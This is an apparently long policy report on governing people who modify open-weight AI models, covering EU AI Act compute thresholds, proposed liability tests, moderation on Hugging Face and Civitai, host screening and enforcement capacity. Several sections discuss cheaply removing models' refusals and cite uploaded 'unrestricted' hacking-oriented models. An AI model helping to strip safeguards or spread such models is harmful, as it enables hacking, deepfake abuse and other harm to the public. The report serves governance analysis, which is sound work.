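The AI Act has a separate rule for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. This rule, Article 25, covers systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and health insurance. Hacker and Holweg explain that a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, by substantially modifying one, or by using another system for a high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial, regardless of how much compute it uses, if the original assessment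 of the system did not cover it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose.

This rule can apply to a company that hasn't trained a model. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a personnel department that screens a few job applicants with ChatGPT becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. It must then document and assess the system and manage its risks. But someone who fine-tunes a chatbot to produce hate speech would not fall under Article 25, because an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system. The rule suits harms that depend on a particular use, such as unfair hiring, but does little about a general model that helps hackers.

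*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the intended purpose of a general-purpose system can also be hard to determine. It adds that a company may have to help someone further down the chain comply even if its own work is outside the high-risk areas. According to Mayer Brown, companies will have longer to prepare because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until technical standards and other support are in place.

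### Other places to draw the line

Williams and colleagues compare many other criteria. An ideal criterion would track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and leave out harmless modifiers, but each one they consider fails at least one of these tests. The last column of the table below applies some of their criteria to a person who spends a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals.

| Possible line | Advantage | Weakness | Would it cover cheap removal of safeguards? |
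|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the firm | Easy to measure; picks firms with resources | Says little about risk | Only if a large firm did it |
| Cost of the modification | Easy to measure | People can stop just below the limit | No |
| Compute used | Easy to measure | People can stop just below the limit | No |
| Amount of training data | More precise than the type of change alone | Misses small, harmful datasets | No |
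| Subject of the training data | Targets work on dangerous topics | Hard to separate weapons data from ordinary biology | Only if the data is on a listed topic |
| Type of change, such as altering safeguards | Tracks some risks well | Ignores how large the change is | Yes |
| Measured gain in capability | Tracks some risks well | Needs tests, and nobody knows the result beforehand | Usually not, because the abilities were already there |

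Measured capability is attractive because cheap changes can have large effects. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain:

Gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute that would have been needed to get the same improvement without the modification. The techniques studied included teaching a model to use a web browser, having it reason step by step, and having it generate several answers and choose the best. The fivefold gains that Williams and colleagues cite use this measure, and many of the techniques gave gains of more than twentyfold.

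A gain of 5 on the 70-billion-weight model would match the effect of training with about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The modification may have cost very little. Some techniques need no training, so a limit on training compute can't cover them.

The 2023 figures come from much weaker models, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. Williams and colleagues themselves consider the measure hard to calculate and interpret. It would probably be easier for a law to use direct tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before and after modification.

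### The test that Williams and colleagues propose

If harm from modified models eventually justifies direct duties on some modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest three questions to identify them.

1. Do the rules for developers cover the original model?
2. Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way?
3. Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk?

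If the answer to question 1 is no, the modifier has no duties. If it is yes, the rules apply to the modifier when the answer to question 2 or question 3 is also yes. Reasons for concern under question 3 include a warning from the developer, a large improvement on tasks in dangerous fields, or heavy use of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest that the compute limit might start at 10 per cent of the threshold that brings developers into the regime. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 operations.

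A modifier within the rules would have to register with the authority, stating which model it had modified, how, and what it planned to do with the result. It would also have to show that the risk remained acceptable. It could do this by showing that the developer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) still held, by adding safeguards, or by confining the model to a restricted environment. Makers of generic drugs have a comparable duty to show that their product is equivalent to the original.

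Three invented modifiers show how the test would work. Suppose each starts with an open-weight model that the developer rules cover.

A medical start-up that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes to answer doctors' questions probably doesn't take on a developer's duties if it doesn't intend to change the safeguards and has had no warning from the developer. But ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. If the start-up tests for this and finds damage, it arguably becomes a knowing modifier once it releases the model. If it never tests, it can say it didn't know, which gives firms a reason not to test. Requiring a short test of whether widely used products still refuse harmful requests would remove this incentive at little cost.

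A security firm trains the model to find and exploit software flaws so that it can test its clients' defences. The firm will probably weaken the model's refusals on purpose, which is enough to bring it within the rules. Even if it doesn't, a large gain in the model's hacking ability should bring the firm within the rules under question 3. The firm could meet its duties by keeping the model on its own servers, limiting access to vetted staff and recording their work, but publishing the weights would be much harder to justify.

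An anonymous uploader who removes a model's refusals and posts the model on a hub plainly falls within the rules. The test classifies this person correctly, but they are unlikely to register or submit evidence.

Question 1 also creates a gap, because it exempts everyone who starts with a model outside the developer rules. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a modifier could, in theory, make a less advanced model dangerous. If California adopted their test alongside SB 53, people who modified Kimi K3 would probably have no duties, since K3 is probably too small for that law. An authority could close the gap by applying question 3 to any model that reached a set score on tests of dangerous abilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train the original model. But that would bring more modifiers under the rules, which Williams and colleagues want to avoid.

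### Combining compute with an assessment of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add an assessment of each modification's likely consequences. The modifier would identify who could be harmed and how, drawing on a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. The modifier would become a provider if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute or if the assessment found a major new risk.

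Unlike the one-third rule, this test can cover changes that involve no training. A company might let a model look up documents in its ordinary archive without becoming a provider. If the model could look up a nuclear agency's files, the assessment might find a catastrophic risk. Removing safeguards by changing the weights would usually count as a substantial modification, however little it cost.

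Hacker and Holweg believe that a court could already read the AI Act this way, by analogy with Article 25. That is uncertain, because Article 25 covers systems, not models, and the Commission has chosen a simpler rule. They therefore also recommend new legislation with intermediate duties. People who substantially modified a model would assess the risks before release, while others would record their changes and a simpler internal analysis. This seems fairer than the present choice between all of a provider's duties and none.

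They also propose running the same tests on the original and modified models. If only the modified one gives dangerous answers, its modifier is probably at fault. To make the comparison possible, developers could voluntarily deposit original versions in a repository, and modifiers could record their changes in a separate register. A developer that deposited nothing might have to prove in court that its original model wasn't the cause, though this would require a new law. The repository would help most with closed models, since many original open weights are already public.

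The same test would decide who is liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer, and may have to compensate people for injuries or damage to their property or data. The directive doesn't cover every kind of harm, and a woman whose face someone has put on a sexual image would generally have to rely on national law for the violation of her personal rights.

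The proposal would deal with dangerous changes that need little compute much better than the one-third rule does, but it would provide less certainty. Hacker and Holweg would usually count reinforcement learning from human feedback as substantial. In one of their examples, fine-tuning on news reports is substantial because the model might falsely accuse someone of a crime. Many ordinary companies could therefore fall within the rules. Hugging Face gains about 70,000 Qwen derivatives a year, so if one in a hundred were substantial, an authority would have 700 new cases a year from that family alone.

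| Modifier | EU one-third rule | Article 25 | Williams and colleagues' test | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical start-up | No | Possibly, if the use is high-risk | Probably not | Only if it finds a major new risk |
| Security firm that adds hacking skill | No, unless it uses a great deal of compute | Probably not | Yes | Probably yes |
| Anonymous uploader who removes safeguards | No | No | Yes | Yes |

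### Gaming the line, or ignoring it

A common objection to all these proposals is that the people who matter most will evade or ignore any rule. The one-third rule is easy to game. Three companies working in sequence could each add 30 per cent of the original model's compute, for a total of 90 per cent, without any of them exceeding a third. The Commission can disregard the arrangement if the companies are acting for the original developer, but three independent modifiers would be harder to deal with.

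The way compute is measured gives modifiers further leeway. The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. If both estimates were off by up to that much, a modifier who reported using exactly one-third of the original training compute could have used anywhere from 18 to 62 per cent. In distillation, the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count, so a modifier could gain a good deal from that model's answers while reporting only its own training.

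Broader standards such as "unacceptable risk" are harder to game because they set no exact threshold for firms to stay just below. But that vagueness also makes honest firms less sure of their duties and lets dishonest firms dispute what the standard means. Williams and colleagues therefore combine specific and general criteria. This is a reasonable compromise if the authority publishes examples and answers small firms' questions quickly.

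Duties placed directly on modifiers mainly affect people who are willing to comply. If most of the harm comes from deliberate misuse, these duties will have only a modest benefit, so regulators should give a lot of weight to evidence about accidental damage when deciding whether to regulate modifiers.

Criminal law can instead draw a line based on purpose. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill from 2025 that would create an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Such an offence applies however little compute the modifier used, and it doesn't burden people who fine-tune models for ordinary work. A similar offence for hacking is much harder to write, because a security firm and a thief may want the same model. The police also still have to identify the offender. When an uploader is anonymous or lives abroad, an authority may have more success approaching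 the companies that store and run the model.

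## Using model hubs and hosting companies as points of control

Hubs and hosts attract regulators because they are few and easy to find, yet much of the use of open models passes through them. A single company, Hugging Face, stores the more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen models that its users have published. According to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, more than 18 million people use the site. Probably a little over 100 hosts worldwide run open models for customers.

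A model hub can only decide which models to distribute and to whom, while a hosting company can also screen requests, close an account or switch a model off.

### What the law could ask of them

| Duty | What a hub could do | What a host could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify people | Check who its busiest uploaders are | Check who is buying access to the strongest models | Loss of privacy; false identities |
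| Label lineage | Require uploaders to name the base model | Tell customers which version it runs, and how compressed | False labels |
| Scan or test | Look for malware; test whether a derivative still refuses harmful requests | Screen requests and answers | Honest security work looks like an attack |
| Remove | Delete a model and ban the account | Stop serving a model or a customer | Copies elsewhere |
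| Keep records | Log uploads and downloads | Log customers and suspicious requests | Loss of privacy |
| Report incidents | Report malware and illegal models | Report suspected attacks | Too many trivial reports |

Hugging Face already exercises some control over the models it hosts. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a button for reporting models that break the rules and a tag that warns of violent or sexual content. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says that a partner company, Protect AI, scans models for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading a model.

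The hub could afford to test whether derivatives still refuse harmful requests if it limited testing to a few important families. Users add about 200 Qwen derivatives a day. If each test took ten minutes on one machine, a day's uploads would need about 33 hours of machine time, which two machines could handle. The largest models would cost more to test, but there are far fewer of them.

Deciding what to do with a model that fails is harder. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) call this one of the trickiest problems in platform governance, because a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. An adapter trained on one woman's photographs is close to content because it has only one obvious purpose, whereas a general model that never refuses a request has thousands of possible uses, most of them harmless.

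### Models without safeguards on Hugging Face

The July 2026 count of more than 6,500 models advertised as having no safeguards is based on tags that uploaders chose. It misses models whose safeguards someone removed without saying so, and it probably includes several compressed copies of the same model. In an investigation that the AI news site Transformer published on 11 November, Stokel-Walker compared these models with Hugging Face's rules.

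Hugging Face's rules ban content designed to disrupt systems, break into them or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to wording quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Another clause lets Hugging Face restrict machine-learning content case by case, and ConductAtlas notes that it sets out no criteria or process. A model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for hacking, so staff have to judge whether the ban applies.

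In early October Hugging Face took down a modified version of a powerful open-weight model that its uploader explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. A month later the same uploader still had several "unrestricted" models on the site. One was another version of the same model, which people could download after accepting some conditions. The uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. A different account offered a model "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. If it removed the model because of its name, uploaders could avoid removal by choosing less explicit names.

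Hugging Face has been inconsistent before about which models it removes. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had deleted models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of President Biden. With sexual deepfakes, it has mostly acted on reports from journalists. Transformer sent the company links to offending models in July 2025, according to its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and Hugging Face removed some of them but did not ban the prolific uploaders. In June 2026, most of those uploaders still appeared to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Leaving the accounts open wastes an opportunity, because the same people can upload replacements.

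The people who make and study tools for removing safeguards have a serious defence. The developer of one tool says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey who criticises the hub, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws. Hugging Face itself had to use an open-weight model during the July break-in. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing every safeguard. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, since nobody can control such a model after its release.

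The defence justifies giving researchers access, but it is weaker as a case for letting anyone download anonymously. Woodward points out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this differs from distributing the result to everyone. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require people to accept conditions before downloading. It could require this for every strong model that fails a refusal test, and also ask for a verified name or employer. A security researcher would lose a few minutes, or perhaps a day if a person has to approve the request.

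### Nvidia's planned purchase

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal had not closed by early December, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that it still needs regulators' clearance. Until the deal closes, Hugging Face sets its own content rules. Nvidia plans to keep the platform independent, so Hugging Face's staff may still write the rules afterwards, but Nvidia will be able to overrule them.

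In his announcement, Huang promises that the hub will support every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. He mentions improving safety and model evaluation but doesn't say what content the hub will allow. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks the promises, includes one that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any removal. Nvidia presumably meant that it won't exclude competitors, but an uploader whose model it deleted could cite the promise in objecting.

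Nvidia could easily pay for better moderation, and it has more to lose from a scandal than a small company. But it also sells the chips that run open models and publishes more open models on the hub than anyone else, so strict rules could hurt its main business. The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Officials also want to know whether Nvidia could use the hub to hurt rivals, which safety rules could help it do. A law that required hubs to remove dangerous models should also require them to publish their reasons and let uploaders appeal to somebody outside the company.

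### What happened when Civitai tightened its rules

The image hub Civitai offers the best evidence of what a ban achieves. In its first round of changes in 2025, Civitai banned some extreme content and made models of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. On 22 May, it announced it would remove every model and image based on a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says the company had to finish the removals within the week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited new AI regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

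Payment companies got Civitai to adopt the rule in a few weeks, because it could not easily do business without them. A legislature might have taken years. The rule was broad enough to cover innocent pictures as well as sexual ones, and even fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Payment companies are unelected, and an artist who loses work to such a rule has no obvious way to challenge it.

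The ban affected a large part of the site. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai before the ban and found that 33,804 (15 per cent) were adapters for imitating real people. Civitai could delete its own copies, but not those that people had already downloaded.

Users had begun saving models on the chat service Discord as soon as Civitai warned of pressure from payment companies. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one for every seven adapters in the survey. The re-uploaded models broke Hugging Face's policy, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Interest in an open model usually lasts about six weeks, so removing one that late does little good.

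Other users took their models to a rival image hub, Tensor.Art. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, under similar pressure. A payment company can press one hub after another to restrict the same models, while a hub's moderators can remove them only from their own site. Payment companies have less power over a site that charges nothing.

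*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined a 4chan community that makes sexual images of real people. Its members shared 98.7 per cent of their sexual models through one public archive of models removed from other sites. Of the models shared through that archive, 63 per cent had been deleted from the original hub at least once but could still be downloaded. The study concludes that hubs should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

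That advice is sound, but the 63 per cent is not the survival rate of deleted models, because the researchers looked only at models that people were still sharing. Any that had disappeared for good could not be in the sample, and some probably had. 404 Media found Telegram users complaining that Civitai had removed models before they could save them, and one prolific creator of such images said they had been really affected by the removals. The community's dependence on a single archive gives regulators another target, if they can reach whoever runs it.

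People may also move to other sites to share the images themselves. In 2025 a notorious deepfake website closed about a week after it became clear that Congress would pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made sharing such images a federal crime. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened next on three other forums. They compared each forum's deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections. In simplified form, the effect at time t is

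Effectₜ = Yₜ − Σ wⱼXⱼₜ

where Yₜ is activity in the deepfake section, Xⱼₜ is activity in another section j, and the weights wⱼ make the mix match the deepfake section as closely as possible before the closure. Sharing and requests rose on all three forums, and some also gained new contributors.

The study is good evidence that people moved, but it can't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure because the two came so close together. A rise on three forums also doesn't show that the total stayed the same. If the closed site had 1,000 posts a week and the other forums gained 400 between them, the total would have fallen by 600.

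### Duties for hosts and cloud companies

Removing a model from a hub has no effect on a host that already has a copy, so hosts need rules of their own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, is the best-known proposal. It suggests that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. These companies would secure their machines and the models on them, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules by cutting off violators.

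Cloud companies wouldn't have to read customers' data to do much of this. They already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because they charge for them. From that they can estimate the training compute:

C = chips × seconds × operations per second × share of capacity used

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training job might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the 10^26 operations in California's law, and a hosting company would find it hard to overlook a customer using that many chips for that long.

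Modifiers are much harder to spot. Eight H100s running for a day perform about 2.8 × 10^20 operations, roughly 360,000 times fewer. In theory, that is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on twice as much text as the attackers used in *Deep Ignorance*. Thousands of ordinary customers rent that much computing power. The proposal was mainly aimed at frontier developers, and it suits overseeing them better than overseeing the many smaller modifiers. But records of who rented which machine would still help investigators after an attack.

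A host that runs a model for paying customers can do more, because requests pass through its software. Civitai, an early example, lets people generate images on its site as well as download models. In December 2023 it responded to press reports by adding a filter meant to stop pictures of people from looking like children. Civitai soon applied the filter to more than 1.4 million images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

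There seems to be no public list of which hosts of open models screen requests or check their customers in 2026, and the available evidence suggests that practices vary. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek-R1 on its cloud in January 2025, it turned on content filtering by default but let customers opt out. Amazon sells filters for the models on its Bedrock service and leaves customers to set them up. Stan reported that almost none of the image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face's site had any moderation. These examples don't establish how many of the 19 hosts selling Kimi K3 on OpenRouter would refuse a dangerous request. A regulator could find out in a week by opening an account with each host and sending them all the same test requests.

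Competition discourages hosts from acting alone, because a host that pays for screening, or wrongly blocks honest requests, may lose business to one that doesn't screen. A legal minimum would remove much of that disadvantage. It could require hosts of the most capable models to verify business customers, screen for a short list of grave harms, and keep records of flagged requests for a few months. Hosts could share one screening model to keep the cost down for small companies.

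Privacy is the main objection, as it is with closed models. Storing only flagged requests would protect most customers' privacy, but the filter would still flag some confidential medical or legal work by mistake. One reason to keep the list of harms short is that strict rules could push customers towards foreign hosts or their own servers, where no screening applies.

### Casual and determined users

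Even well-run hubs and hosts can't stop everyone. Alibaba's ModelScope offers many of the models on Hugging Face, and American and European regulators have little power over it. People can also share files directly, as they did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and no hub or host can control a model once it is on a home computer. Kimi K3's files total 1,561 gigabytes and would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, while a 200-megabyte image adapter would take 16 seconds. Deepfake models are therefore easy to copy and hide, but sharing a modified version of K3 means storing and sending more than a terabyte. Even if nobody shares one, anyone with the skill can download the official K3 and remove its safeguards themselves.

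These routes all take effort that many people won't make. As a hypothetical example, suppose 900 casual users and 100 determined ones would download a harmful model from a hub. After the hub removes it, 60 per cent of the casual users give up and all the determined ones find another copy. The number of users falls from 1,000 to 460, or by 54 per cent. If each casual user would have caused one unit of harm and each determined user ten, total harm falls from 1,900 units to 1,360, or by 28 per cent. A large fall in downloads may therefore bring a smaller fall in harm.

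How much model hubs and hosting companies can prevent depends on the kind of harm. A teenager who wants a sexual picture of a classmate may give up if the first site they find refuses, so even imperfect controls can spare some victims. Hubs and hosts can do a lot about this sort of abuse, particularly if they check models before publication and ban repeat uploaders. Someone planning a biological attack needs only one working copy of a model and has a strong motive to keep looking. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". For a determined attacker who has already downloaded a model, the remaining chokepoints are probably outside AI, at the companies that sell DNA or the hospitals that install security fixes.

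## Setting rules for deployers and inspecting them with limited staff

Some rules depend on what people do with a model, not on who built it. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans has the same duties whether the model came from OpenAI, Moonshot or its own engineers. Such rules cover many of the small fine-tuners, deployers and open-weight users, but they cover far more firms than any authority can visit.

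### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties the AI Act places on deployers who use AI for high-risk purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person with the authority to oversee the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A deployer with reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

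A firm can do most of this without knowing how the model works. A hospital that used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first would have these duties, but one that used it only to summarise notes probably wouldn't. The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist at home has no duties.

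The duties for high-risk uses have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July but left some other rules on schedule and added a new ban.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support for staff to learn about AI | February 2025; weakened in July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling some AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
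| Ban on AI systems for nudification and child abuse images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. An employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years.

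The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the postponement did not affect the transparency rules. Banks must therefore tell customers about chatbots now, although the high-risk duties come later (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

### Regulators that already oversee deployers

Employers, lenders and hospitals also answer to regulators enforcing laws that mostly don't mention AI. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission case alleging that its hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The commission did not need to know who had built the software. In 2025 the lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts, whose attorney general alleged that its AI lending models disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen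 applicants.

In a 2024 medical case, the Texas attorney general, rather than a medical regulator, took action against a supplier, Pieces Technologies. The company sold Texas hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and the state alleged that the software's advertised error rate was misleading. Pieces agreed to disclose more about the software's limits and paid no fine.

Regulators who know a field can judge a decision without examining the model behind it, but they often learn of a problem only when someone complains. The iTutorGroup case began after a rejected applicant applied again with a more recent birth date and got an interview, a test few people would think of trying.

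### Suing the deployer

A customer can sometimes win compensation without proving anything about the model. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its chatbot had given wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

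Tort law suits cases like this, with a known defendant and a loss that the defendant can easily pay. It gives much less protection against a harm larger than everything the defendant owns. Suppose p is the chance of a harm in a year, L is its size and A is the firm's assets. The most the firm can expect to pay is

Expected payment = p × min(L, A)

If a firm with €1 million has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing €500 million of damage, the expected damage is €500,000 a year but the firm's expected payment is €1,000. The firm would lose money by spending more than that on precautions. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could pay larger claims and charge careless firms more. But insurers would struggle to set premiums while investigators can trace so few harms to a model.

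Small firms may also escape liability because they acted reasonably. A court might accept that a dentist could not have found a hidden fault in a chatbot. The patient could try suing the model's supplier, but the developer of an open-weight model may be abroad, and its licence probably disclaims liability.

### Offences aimed at acts and tools

Criminal law can deal with someone who doesn't run a business that regulators could inspect and has little money to lose. In October 2024, an English court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for crimes that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. The law already prohibited the images, however he made them.

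The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 proposed up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. This would let police act on a model they found on a seized computer even if they found no images. The government later proposed letting approved organisations test whether models can produce these images, since testers might otherwise commit a crime by checking.

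The EU's new ban treats suppliers and deployers differently. A supplier may not sell or release a system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or any child abuse images. A supplier also may not sell or release a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose, so a photographer who uses an image editor without reasonable safeguards for ordinary work does not break it.

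This could cover several of the tools on Hugging Face that undressed the person in a test picture on request. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a court may have to decide whether an adapter file on its own is one. A person who makes such images privately isn't a deployer, which leaves many of the people who misuse these tools to national criminal law.

San Francisco has had some success against suppliers. Its city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. Users outside the state could presumably still reach some of them.

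A court order also has little effect on someone abroad until they enter the country that issued it. Anthony Rotondo, who had posted sexual deepfakes of Australian women, told Australia's online safety regulator that its removal notice meant nothing to him because he didn't live there. He later came to Australia, and in September 2025 a court ordered him to pay A$343,500.

| Kind of rule | Anonymous person | Actor abroad | Harm too large to compensate | Small firm that can't judge its model |
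|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer duties | Little effect | Can apply if people in the EU use the results, but hard to enforce | A firm may stop a faulty system in time | Can follow instructions and report problems |
| Existing regulators | Little effect | Can refuse a licence to operate locally | Some can act before harm occurs | May break the law without realising |
| Tort law | The victim must first find a name | Hard to collect the money | Weak deterrent | May escape liability if it took reasonable care |
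| Criminal offences | Payment or hub records may identify the person | Needs extradition or travel | May deter some people, but can't repair the damage | Little risk unless it has a criminal purpose |

### What deployers know and do

Firms often use AI that they only partly understand. In a 2024 survey of 118 UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 per cent said they understood it completely. About a third of the uses came from outside suppliers, which helps to explain why many firms' understanding was partial. Banks have more specialists than most companies and a regulator that asks about their models, so a typical small deployer probably knows less.

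Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers soon afterwards and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. This discretion makes it almost impossible for outsiders to measure compliance.

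Inspectors also need to know what to look for. When the city's enforcement department reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 report, state auditors identified at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Even firms that try to comply may be unable to prove it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often produce an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight, but an inspector would want to know who reviews the system, what makes that person intervene, and what happened the last time it went wrong. Most medium-sized companies have rules for keeping records, but many can't show that the rules cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. These observations come from practitioners' experience, not a survey, so they don't measure how common the weaknesses are.

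### How many inspectors there are

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave a lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

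The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should oversee general-purpose models alone by 2030. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted continuing criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

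Most of this concerns a fairly small number of developers. National market surveillance authorities check most AI systems after they reach the market, and can demand documents and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service (2026)). In Germany that authority is mainly the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks. It took on the AI role on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur (2026)).

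The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), estimates how many hours the authorities will need. The last column below shows how many thorough checks would fit into those hours if each took 40 hours.

| German authority | Planned hours a year for market surveillance | Most checks possible at 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|
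| Bundesnetzagentur | 28,480 | 712 |
| BaFin, the financial regulator | 31,333 | 783 |
| State authorities | 275,360 | 6,884 |

The real number of checks will be lower, because the hours also cover investigations and follow-up. The bill gives no estimate of the time for a typical case, on the grounds that cases vary so much that any figure would be falsely precise. BaFin expects to spend more time on AI in finance than the Bundesnetzagentur expects to spend on everything in its own remit. Most of the capacity is in the states, whose inspectors already examine products such as technical equipment and will now also check the AI in them.

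The bill provides for 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, ten of them in support roles. A government answer published by the Deutscher Bundestag puts the number of full-time posts for overseeing both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, at 34 in January 2026. The industry association Bitkom expects just over 60 additional staff across the authorities and argues that the authorities can cope only by using AI themselves. *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), comments on the draft law by another association, KI Bundesverband, warns that a company selling software to schools might have to deal with 16 state authorities, some of which may not find enough staff.

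### What fifty inspectors could check

Suppose an authority has 50 inspectors who each spend 1,500 hours a year on checks, and each check takes 40 hours. They can do

50 × 1,500 / 40 = 1,875 checks a year

The most-downloaded 1.5 per cent of Hugging Face's 2.96 million models is about 44,400 repositories, so checking each one once would take about 24 years. The inspectors would never finish, because the hub gains about 2,500 models a day. If 1.5 per cent of those became popular, inspectors would have nearly 13,700 new ones to check every year, seven times what they could manage.

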